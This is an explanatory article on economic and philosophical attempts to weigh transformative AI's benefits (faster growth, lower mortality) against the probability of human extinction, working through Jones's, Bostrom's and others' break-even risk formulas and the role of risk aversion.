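# Attempts to quantify transformative AI's benefits against the probability of extinction

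## What has to be measured to weigh AI's benefits against extinction

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might cure most diseases, lengthen lives and make everyone far richer, but it might also kill everyone, for instance because its builders fail to give it goals compatible with human survival. A few economists and philosophers have tried to measure both outcomes in the same units and calculate how high a chance of extinction the benefits would justify. Their answers range from a small fraction of one percent to more than 90%.

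A cure for cancer and the end of humanity can be compared in numbers if both are measured in the same unit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likens the situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have bypass surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but can expect several more months without the operation and many more years, in better health, if it succeeds. Both options can be measured in years of life, so the patient can weigh them. Calculations about AI extend this reasoning to whole populations, which raises difficulties that a single patient does not face.

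### The break-even rule

The attempts that arrive at a tolerable risk share one inequality. Let U₀ stand for the value of the future without the AI, U₁ for the value of the future with it if all goes well, and δ for the extinction probability, the chance that developing or using advanced AI kills all humans. If everyone dies, the remaining value is zero. Using AI therefore yields (1 − δ) × U₁ on average, and it beats going without AI when

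(1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀.

The two sides are equal when δ reaches

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The break-even risk is the probability of extinction below which using AI has a higher expected value than not using it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) calls this the cutoff, above which AI is too dangerous to use.

For example, suppose everyone alive has 40 years left, and AI would raise that to 80. Then U₀ is 40, U₁ is 80, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. At an extinction probability of 40%, people can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 years with AI, more than the 40 they have without it. At 60%, they can expect only 32.

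Under the rule, the break-even risk depends on the proportional gain. Four extra years on top of the 40 would give a break-even risk of about 9%, and a tenfold increase to 400 years would give 90%. The gamble risks the whole future, including the part people would have had anyway, so a benefit that sounds very large can justify only a modest risk.

The inequality also makes the ethical assumption that a 10% chance that everybody dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel these differ, and that taking this instinct into account could lead to lower cutoffs. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason for the instinct, which is that a population can recover from individual deaths through reproduction but can't recover from extinction.

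### Five choices behind the number

The 50% figure in the toy case would change with a different unit of value, baseline, degree of risk aversion, discount rate or rule for who counts.

The toy case uses years of life as its unit. Bostrom does too, but he weights each year by how good it is, which gives quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). In his simplest model, the value of a future is its quality weight divided by the mortality rate, the yearly probability of dying. If that rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it. Jones instead uses a utility function, a rule that turns consumption or years of life into a number for how good they are for a person. The choice of unit matters because the calculation omits any benefit the unit doesn't cover, such as higher incomes if it counts only life-years, or a cure if it counts only consumption.

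The baseline is what would happen without the AI in question. The toy case assumes that medicine stays at its present level. If ordinary research would have raised the 40 years to 50 anyway, the break-even risk drops to 1 − 50/80, or 37.5%. Jones's simplest model similarly assumes that incomes stay constant forever unless people use AI, while his second assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year in any case. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's work, among other things by adding growth without AI. The break-even risk always falls as prospects without AI improve and rises as they worsen, and Bostrom stresses that a world that forgoes superintelligence still faces disease, ageing and dangers from other new technologies.

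The toy case ignores risk aversion by treating 80 years as exactly twice as good as 40. On that assumption, a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death would be a fair bet. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept it, and that they might refuse even with a $10,000 bonus. Economists represent this reluctance with a parameter, γ, for how quickly extra consumption or extra life loses value as a person has more of it. For QALYs, Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 from health economics. Under the standard formula, a doubled life is then worth about 1.67 times the original, and the break-even risk in the toy case falls from 50% to about 40%.

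A discount rate reduces the weight of future benefits and losses by a fixed percentage each year. A year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today at 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, and for between a fifth and a quarter at his low rate of 1.5%. In the toy case without risk aversion, a 3% rate shrinks the 40 years to about 23 and the 80 years to about 30, which gives a break-even risk of roughly 23%. Discounting lowers the break-even risk here because the extra years come at the end and lose most of their weight, while the danger comes at the start. A higher discount rate can instead raise the break-even risk when the benefit comes early. It does so in Jones's formula for a sudden jump to unlimited income, because it shrinks the value of the ordinary growth that people would have enjoyed later without AI.

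The last question is who counts. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matter. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice matters too. Suppose that later generations together weigh ten times as much as the people now alive, and that AI does nothing for them. The value without AI is then 40 + 400, the value with it is 80 + 400, and the break-even risk falls to about 8%. But if AI doubles the value of the later lives as well, the break-even risk returns to 50%. Jones gives an example with this structure, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long each of them lives. The impersonal view therefore makes the rule more cautious when future people stand to gain proportionally less from AI than present people do, or would gain the same things later anyway.

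This choice is easy to overlook in the growth models because it is part of the discount rate. Jones allows for a growing population by subtracting its growth rate from the discount rate, as do Growiec and Prettner. If the discount rate is 3% and the population grows by 1% a year, adding up everyone's welfare means discounting the future at only 2%.

### Why the shape of utility matters so much

Years of life are easy to compare, but income is harder because its value depends heavily on how much a person already has. An extra thousand dollars is worth a lot to the poor and less to the rich, as Jones puts it in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

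Most of the growth models capture this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Jones writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death. When γ equals 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. Here γ applies to consumption, so its values have nothing to do with Bostrom's 0.26 for QALYs. (Growiec and Prettner call the same parameter θ.)

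Whether γ is above 1 is decisive. Jones sets today's average US consumption at 1 and today's utility at 6. With γ = 1, utility is 6 + log c, which rises without limit. With γ = 2, it is 7 − 1/c, which never exceeds 7 however large c becomes. Economists call this bounded utility. The table applies the break-even rule to an immediate and permanent rise in consumption, compared with staying at today's level.

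| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.69 | 10% | 6.50 | 8% |
| 10 | 8.30 | 28% | 6.90 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12.91 | 54% | 6.999 | 14% |
| Infinite | Infinite | 100% | 7 | 14% |

The two columns hardly differ for a doubling of income, but they differ greatly for the enormous gains that people expect from transformative AI. Observations of how people behave at ordinary incomes don't cover gains that large. Jones finds the 100% in the last row unappealing and takes this as a reason to focus on values of γ above 1.

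The 14% ceiling on acceptable extinction risk depends on which level of consumption is assigned zero utility. In Jones's version, a person today already has six sevenths of the utility that any income could bring. Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility to the minimum consumption that keeps a person alive. In their function with γ = 2, someone who consumes a hundred times that minimum has 99% of the maximum utility, so no rise in income could justify an extinction risk above 1%. Any calculation of this type therefore needs evidence of how much better life today is than death.

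### What a year of life is worth

Jones takes that evidence from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million. The EPA stresses in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that this figure is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

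Jones assumes a value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live for another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. His paper puts average consumption in the United States at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This is the source of the 6 in the table above. When consumption is set to 1, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals utility, so ū has to be 6 when γ = 1 and 7 when γ = 2.

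The figure of 6 is sensitive to the level of consumption assumed. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) keeps the $10 million but uses average consumption for 2023, $56,000. The remaining life of a 40-year-old is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of the 40 years. Replacing 6 with 4.5 would raise the highest break-even risk in the γ = 2 column from 14% to 18%, a noticeable change but a small one compared with the effect of changing γ.

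A more serious worry is that the value of a statistical life describes choices about small risks. EPA rules, for example, typically lower a person's yearly risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000. For a 1% risk, multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life gives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, which Jones notes is more than a year's GDP per head. For a 50% risk, it would give $5 million, which hardly anyone has. The models avoid this problem by using a utility function to value large risks. But the results for the large risks that matter here then depend on the assumed shape of that function, and the evidence from wages and consumer purchases only determines its starting point.

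### Who has tried

The attempts use a few kinds of models. Growth models compare a richer future with extinction, and Jones's second model also includes longer lives. Jones says his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. In his 2025 paper, he assumes that AI will come and calculates how much society should spend on making it safer. Bostrom's life-expectancy models start from individual mortality. The simplest, a go/no-go model, compares using AI now with never using it, as the break-even rule does. His others are timing models, in which people can also wait until AI is safer.

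Lives-saved claims count the deaths that AI might prevent but leave out the probability of extinction. Some optimistic essays describe the benefits at length but give few figures. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote one in 2024 that both Jones and Bostrom cite.

| Attempt | Year | Unit of value | States a break-even risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth models: Jones | 2023 | Utility from consumption and years lived | Yes |
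| Growth models: Growiec and Prettner | 2025 | Utility from consumption | Yes |
| Spending model: Jones | 2025 | Years of consumption | No, it states a level of spending |
| Life-expectancy models: Bostrom | 2026 | Life-years and QALYs | Yes |
| Lives-saved claims | Various | Deaths prevented | No |
| Optimistic essays: Amodei | 2024 | No single unit | No |

A claim about lives saved lacks most of what the rule requires, though it can look like the most concrete entry in the table. Such a claim could start from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. To turn this into a value for U₁, one would have to know how many of those deaths AI could prevent, how soon, and how many more years each survivor would live. A tally of lives counts a prevented death that adds two years the same as one that adds fifty, even though the second adds twenty-five times as many life-years.

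## Faster economic growth against extinction risk

*The AI Dilemma*, by Jones, uses two models to weigh economic growth against extinction. In the first, a society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the second, it decides once whether to use AI at all. Jones circulated the working paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024.

### Running AI until life becomes too valuable to risk

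Suppose AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year it runs, it has a probability δ of killing everyone. Here δ is a yearly risk, whereas in the break-even rule it was the whole extinction probability. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones multiplies this probability by the utility of the higher consumption and finds the T that maximizes the product.

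He finds it by comparing what one more year of AI brings with what it costs. It brings an increase of g in consumption. It costs a probability δ of losing everything that life is worth, which he expresses in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Running AI for longer pays as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g. The best time to stop is therefore when

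v(c) = g/δ.

For the average American today, v is 6, as in the previous section, meaning that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. As people grow richer, v rises because an extra dollar becomes less useful while life becomes more enjoyable. How fast v rises depends on γ. If γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, which rises very slowly. If γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which more than doubles when consumption doubles.

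Jones assumes that AI would raise economic growth (g) to 10% a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years, and says he is giving AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries annual extinction risks (δ) of 1% and 2%, and calls both values completely made up. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so in his model a society should run AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| γ | Years of AI at δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at δ = 2% |
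|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

In the first row, v has to rise from 6 to 10, so the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4. Consumption therefore has to grow 55-fold, from $40,000 a year to about $2.2 million, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, an online seminar at Princeton, compares this increase to that of the last two thousand years. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%.

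Even with γ = 1, accepting the one-in-three risk of extinction raises people's expected utility only a little, from 6 if they never use AI to 6.7. They have a 0.67 chance of surviving, with a utility of 10 if they do.

The last column contains zeros because the expected loss from AI exceeds the gain even in the first year of use. A 2% risk of losing something worth six years of consumption is equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption, and AI adds only 10%. Since v rises with income, the trade would be even worse in every later year. The best running time reaches zero at a yearly risk of 1.67%, where six times the risk equals the 10% gain. This limit is the same for every γ because all three versions start from v = 6. With γ = 1, the best running time falls steeply as the risk approaches the limit, to 20 years at 1.25% and less than seven at 1.5%. Jones points out that our uncertainty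 about the danger surely includes both 1% and 2%, so someone with γ = 1 who can't tell which is right doesn't know whether to run AI for decades or not at all.

With γ = 1, the formula also implies that making AI safer than this raises the total extinction risk a society would accept, because the society would use the AI for so much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would run the AI for 940 years and accept a total risk of 61%. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

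These results rest on strong simplifications. Although T is a number of years, all the growth and danger in the model arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. People therefore don't wait 40 years to become rich and can't stop early after a warning. This is also why neither the discount rate nor the size of the population affects the answer. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, study dangers that mount over time. Incomes in Jones's model never grow without AI, so its estimate of AI's benefits also includes gains that ordinary research would have brought anyway.

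### One decision about permanent growth

Jones adds the missing baseline in his second model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. But there is some probability that everyone dies at the moment people start using AI. He sets the mortality rate at 1% a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and discounts the future by another 1% a year after allowing for births, so the weight on the future falls by a total of 2% a year.

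For γ = 2, the calculation fits in one line. Utility is 7 − 1/c, and adding it up over the whole future gives

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g).

Infinite consumption from the first day would be worth 350. Growth of 2% gives 350 − 25 = 325, where 25 is the value people lose because their consumption is finite. This loss shrinks as growth speeds up, so growth of 10% gives 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The break-even risk for 10% growth instead of 2% is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

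The table gives the break-even risk for a range of growth rates, assuming AI doesn't change mortality. The rows for 10% growth and infinite consumption come from Jones, and the others follow from his formula.

| Growth with AI (2% without) | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 17% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
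| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The figures are much higher if AI also halves mortality. A later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), puts the cutoff at "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. That fits γ = 3, but the figure for γ = 2 in Jones's own table is more than twice as high.

In the last row, with γ = 2, infinite wealth for everyone justifies a risk of only 7.1%. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, the future would be worth 300 on the scale above, and no amount of wealth could raise that beyond 350. Ordinary growth of 2% a year provides half of that possible gain of 50 without any danger. Growth of 10% adds another 17, and a singularity would add only about 8 more. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

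The singularity formula separates the two reasons for the low figure:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r).

Here g₀ is growth without AI and r is the discount rate, 2% a year. With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7, the 14% ceiling from the previous section, and the second is 1/2, because people would get half of the possible gain even without AI. With γ = 3, the factors are 1/13 and 1/3. A lower r shrinks the second factor, and if r falls to zero, the break-even risk does too, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited improvement.

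### How much faster AI might make the economy grow

Raising annual economic growth from 2% to 3% would be a remarkable achievement for a single technology. For γ = 2, it would increase the value of the future from 325 to 330, which justifies an extinction risk of 1.5%. This is almost a third of the risk justified by 10% growth, for an eighth of the extra growth. The share is so large because the first additional percentage point is the most valuable.

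Many economists would consider even 3% growth optimistic. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy. The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year around 2050, about as fast as now. In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects 3.5% around 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3%. Compared with 2% growth without AI, these two rates give break-even risks of 2.1% and 3.4% for γ = 2. Both risks are somewhat too high because Jones's formula needs growth per person, while the forecasts are for total GDP, which also grows with the population.

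More evidence about AI's abilities may not settle the question. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI will exist.

Some estimates are much lower. Karger and colleagues describe a 2024 calculation by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who concludes that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. If that boost lasted forever, it would justify an extinction risk of 0.13%. The result depends heavily on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and reached a very different conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) also uses his framework, but with time savings measured in experiments, and estimates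 productivity growth of about 20% over a decade. That is roughly 1.8 percentage points a year, which would put the break-even risk at 2.4%, again on the generous assumption that the boost never ends.

So far, the data provide little basis for choosing between them. In a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appears small.

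People close to the AI industry expect far faster growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15% a year and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. The two economists consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about how rich people will be rather than how fast the economy will grow. Doubling the economy in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while making it ten times as large takes 16.6%. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

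Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that very capable machines may add little to growth for a long time because production needs many different tasks, and the slowest ones, or "weak links", hold back the rest. In their main calibration, if AI took over cognitive tasks that make up a third of GDP and performed them with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18%. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation, but exceeds 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Bayesian Investor, in the personal blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

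In 2023, Jones assumed that AI would bring 10% growth immediately. In his simulations with Tonetti, growth comes close to that rate before 2100 only if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and even then it takes about 15 years. If growth stays at 2% for 15 years before jumping to 10%, while the extinction risk still comes at the start, the break-even risk for γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.7%.

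When γ is 2 or more, the disagreement about growth changes the break-even risk by a few percentage points. Raising assumed growth from Moll and Imas's 4% to Aschenbrenner's 30% increases that risk from 2.5% to 6.3%. When γ is close to 1, the same change raises it from 12% to 63%.

Jones also supposes that faster growth and greater danger go together, since an AI that can transform the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, doubts that people would see the growth first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his expectation that growth stays at 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. Jones has since come closer to this worry in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking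 a single link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab, long before AI can run the rest of the economy.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic's economics team, presents growth scenarios, the most extreme of which has GDP 32% higher by 2030. It covers only the benefit side of the comparison because its model leaves out possible catastrophic risks, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

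The assumption that growth would be 2% without AI is also a guess. In his 2025 lecture, Jones suggests that electricity, engines and the internet may have kept growth from slowing rather than sped it up, and that AI could do the same. If growth would otherwise drop to 1%, an AI that holds it at 2% has a break-even risk of 2.6% for γ = 2. That is higher than the break-even risk for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 3%, even though growth would stay at its current rate.

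### What evidence there is for γ

Much depends on γ, but Jones doesn't estimate it. He refers to a large literature in macroeconomics that uses values of 1 and above. He also prefers values above 1 because he dislikes the 100% break-even risk, but this means choosing the assumption for its conclusion, which gives a sceptic no evidence about people's preferences. Economists infer those preferences from people's choices about work, insurance and investments.

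A higher wage gives people a reason to work more, because each hour pays better, and a reason to work less, because they need the extra money less. In the standard model, these effects cancel out when γ is 1, and hours fall as wages rise when γ is above 1. Jones remarks that people work less and retire earlier as they get richer, which would suggest a γ above 1. But taxes, pensions and labour laws have changed over the same period, so preferences may not explain all of the decline.

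Insurance gives a more direct measure of γ, because economists can infer it from how much more than the average loss people pay for cover. For example, a person with a 1% chance of losing half of their consumption has an average loss of 0.5%. To remove this risk, they would pay up to 0.69% of their consumption if γ is 1, 0.99% if it is 2, and 1.47% if it is 3. But people also buy expensive insurance for phones and suitcases, where the possible losses are too small relative to lifetime income for any plausible γ to explain the purchase. It is hard to know how much of the demand for other insurance has the same unexplained cause.

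Investors reveal their γ by the proportion of their wealth they hold in shares. A textbook rule sets this proportion equal to the extra return on shares divided by γ times the variance of that return. If shares earn 5 percentage points more than safe bonds, with a standard deviation of 20%, an investor with γ = 1 should borrow money and hold 125% of their wealth in shares. For γ = 2 the proportion is 63%, and for γ = 3 it is 42%. However, the high past returns on American shares would require a γ far above 3, given how little total consumption fluctuates. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle, and many take it as a sign that the model is missing something. Taken literally, such a high γ would make the case against gambling overwhelming, since with γ = 10 Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of 0.18% for a singularity.

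Another test is how the value of a statistical life differs between richer and poorer people. In the model, doubling consumption raises this value to 2.2 times its former level with γ = 1, and to 4.3 times with γ = 2. The US Department of Transportation assumes that the value rises in proportion to income, so it would only double, which fits a γ of about 1 or slightly less. Trends in health spending instead suggest a higher γ. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a 2016 paper in which Jones shows that health has taken up a growing share of both research and total spending, as one would expect if people care more about survival, relative to other consumption, as they get richer. An ageing population and rising medical prices could produce the same trend.

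The different kinds of evidence conflict over the range in which the break-even risk changes most. Even a precise estimate wouldn't be enough, because all of these choices take place at ordinary incomes, and the gains in Jones's first model go far beyond them. According to Jones, GDP per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. But the known cases all lie between poverty and present-day American affluence, and nobody has observed a whole society moving from $40,000 a year to $2.2 million.

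The standard utility function fills this gap by assuming that γ is the same at every level of income, but the data don't establish this. For example, utility could be logarithmic up to ten times today's consumption and flat after that. People with such preferences would work, insure and invest almost exactly like people with γ = 1. Yet in the simple comparison with today's level of consumption, they would accept at most a 28% risk of death in exchange for infinite wealth, while people with γ = 1 would accept any risk below 100%.

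The value of future wealth also depends on what there will be to buy. Jones jokes that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV or a third iPhone, which is a fair summary of the case for a high γ if AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper. But growth since 1870 has consisted largely of things that nobody could buy then, such as antibiotics and air travel. If AI invents goods of that kind, the habits of today's rich are weak evidence of how much future wealth would be worth.

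### Why poorer people would accept more risk

The average American in Jones's first model accepts a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.67% in return for 10% growth. If γ = 1, someone with a fiftieth of that income has a v of about 2.1, meaning a year of life is worth 2.1 years of their consumption, so their limit is 4.8%. Income makes a bigger difference if γ = 2. A person with half the average American's consumption would then accept up to 4% a year, and a person with twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Poorer people accept more risk because an extra dollar benefits them more, which makes a year of life worth fewer years of consumption and faster growth worth more by comparison.

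Jones concludes in his interview with SIEPR that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to take risks with AI if it greatly improves their living standards. That condition is demanding. The model gives everyone the same percentage growth, but the actual gains could go mostly to the owners of AI companies in rich countries. He also says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may accept more risk. Since they are rich, the reason would be an unusually low γ. Whoever decides, the risk falls on everyone, including people who would have refused it.

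The figures for the poor are less trustworthy than the direction of the effect. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which drops to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level utility is negative, which implies that life is worse than death for billions of people, though they show no sign of thinking so. Jones notes that v may not be able to fall below 1, since anyone would give up their consumption to stay alive, but with γ = 2 it falls below 1 when consumption is under about $11,400 a year. Setting γ to 1 avoids most of this problem, because utility then stays positive down to about $100 a year.

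## Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

Extra money is worth less to people the more they already have, but an extra year of life keeps most of its value however rich they are. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, suggest that people who already own plenty would rather have another year of life than a third car. They use this to explain why the share of its resources that the United States spends on health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000.

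In their simplest model, the value of a lifetime is life expectancy multiplied by yearly utility. Living 1% longer always adds 1% to that value, while consuming 1% more adds only 1/v percent, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Since v is about 6 for the average American, living 1% longer is as good as consuming 6% more. This difference grows with income because v does. With γ = 2, yearly utility is currently 6 and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth is worth no more than a 17% longer life, which is less than seven extra years for a 40-year-old with 40 years left.

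Hall and Jones calculate that the best share of spending to devote to health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. In their model, this share would stop rising if no medical care could keep anyone alive past 100. The model leaves out health insurance and other institutions, so the actual rise in health spending is consistent with their theory but doesn't confirm it.

### How lower mortality enters Jones's model

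Jones's second model applies the same reasoning to AI. The value of the future is

U(g, m) = N₀ū/(ρ − b + m) + N₀c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ) × 1/(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g),

where N₀ is today's population, c₀ is today's consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption, m is the mortality rate, b is the birth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The formula in the previous section was the special case with γ = 2 and a mortality rate of 1%.

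The mortality rate is always added to the discount rate and has the same effect. Someone who faces a 1% risk of death each year has a 61% chance of being alive in 50 years, so on average they will enjoy only 61% of the benefits available in that year. At 0.5%, the chance is 78%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) credits this idea to Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model, in which mortality alone produces a constant discount rate.

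Jones assumes that a successful AI would halve mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Combined with 10% growth, this raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29.0% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3. Replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption, with mortality still halved, raises these figures only slightly, to 30.4% and 26.9%.

### Separating the medical gain from the growth

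Jones reports halved mortality only in combination with faster growth, but his formula can also value it alone. For γ = 2 and v = 6, the constant ū is 7. With ρ − b = 1%, and with today's population and consumption set to 1, the formula becomes

U(g, m) = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

The break-even risk is 1 − 325/U, since 325 is the value of the future without AI.

| Scenario | Growth | Mortality | U | Break-even risk |
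|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 350 − 25 = 325 | – |
| Faster growth only | 10% | 1% | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Mortality 10% lower | 2% | 0.9% | 368.4 − 25.6 = 342.8 | 5.2% |
| Mortality halved | 2% | 0.5% | 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Mortality halved and faster growth | 10% | 0.5% | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0 | 29.0% |

Faster growth can only bring people closer to the ceiling of 350, and ordinary growth already gets them to 325. Lower mortality raises the ceiling to 467. Of the total gain of 133 in the last row, halved mortality alone would bring 113, and faster growth alone would bring 17. The remaining 3 come from having more time to enjoy the higher incomes.

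In the model, a 10% fall in mortality, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 111 years, is worth slightly more than growth of 10% a year forever. Such a health gain is far less extraordinary than growth at five times the historical rate. American life expectancy rose by a larger proportion between 1950 and 2000, from 68.2 to 76.9 years, according to Hall and Jones.

The value of halved mortality also hardly depends on γ. With ordinary growth, it justifies a risk of 28% for γ = 1.01, 26% for γ = 2 and 25% for γ = 3. Faster growth alone justifies 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% for the same values. Growth is therefore worth more than health when γ is close to 1, and much less when γ is 2 or above. In that higher range, the break-even risk depends mainly on the medical assumption. It is about 5% if AI would lower mortality by a tenth, and about 26% if by half. Even a perfect growth forecast would barely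 reduce this uncertainty.

Houlden explains why the figures settle near 25%. If changes in consumption are ignored, the value of a life is proportional to 1/(0.01 + m), where 0.01 is the discount rate and m is the mortality rate. A life is then worth 50 discounted years at a mortality rate of 1% and 66.7 at 0.5%, so the break-even risk is 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. Doubling life expectancy makes a life worth only a third more because discounting reduces the value of distant years most. Without discounting, the break-even risk would be 50%, as in the toy case at the beginning.

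### What "in the same units" means

Jones explains the large effect by saying that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change the probability of being alive, so they can be compared without a utility function for money. If AI adds an extinction risk of δ in each year of its use, and the yearly mortality rate from other causes is m, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T). Only the sum of the two rates matters, a point Jones also made in a 2025 talk using the example of dying from cancer or from AI. An AI that lowers yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction therefore leaves everyone's chance of survival unchanged, and any growth it brings is a pure gain.

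Jones had treated individual deaths and extinction as equivalent long before he wrote about AI. An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) describes an economy in which faster growth raises the death rate. Jones notes that this rate can represent separate deaths, like those from asbestos, or a single disaster that kills everyone, like a nuclear war. A later draft (Jones 2013) compares research to Russian roulette. Each generation can do research that will probably make it richer but might kill it. If γ is 1 or more, people eventually become so rich that they prefer to stop doing the research.

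In the later draft, scientists can also work on life-saving technologies, which people want more of as they get richer. According to the abstract of the published version, *Life and Growth* (2016), the best rate of consumption growth may be far below what is feasible, and in some cases zero. The high value of life was thus originally an argument for caution, but in the AI model it becomes an argument for taking a risk, because Jones assumes that the same technology that might kill everyone would also keep people alive.

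Houlden adds population growth to Jones's first model, in which a 2% yearly extinction risk was too high to justify any use of AI. If AI also made the population grow by 1% a year, the society would behave as if the risk were 1%, and with γ = 1 it would run the AI for 40 years. If the population growth rate equaled the extinction risk, the society would never have a reason to stop. The formula counts newborns as making up for the deaths of people already alive, which few people would accept.

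Lower mortality could also include a smaller risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or asteroids. Growiec and Prettner point out that this would work like Jones's medical gain and would always favour using AI. They doubt it matters much, because AI might raise those other risks instead and because they consider the danger from AI itself several orders of magnitude larger. Removing a background risk of 0.01% a year, for instance, would justify an extinction risk from AI of only about 0.5% for γ = 2.

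### Where the equation can fail

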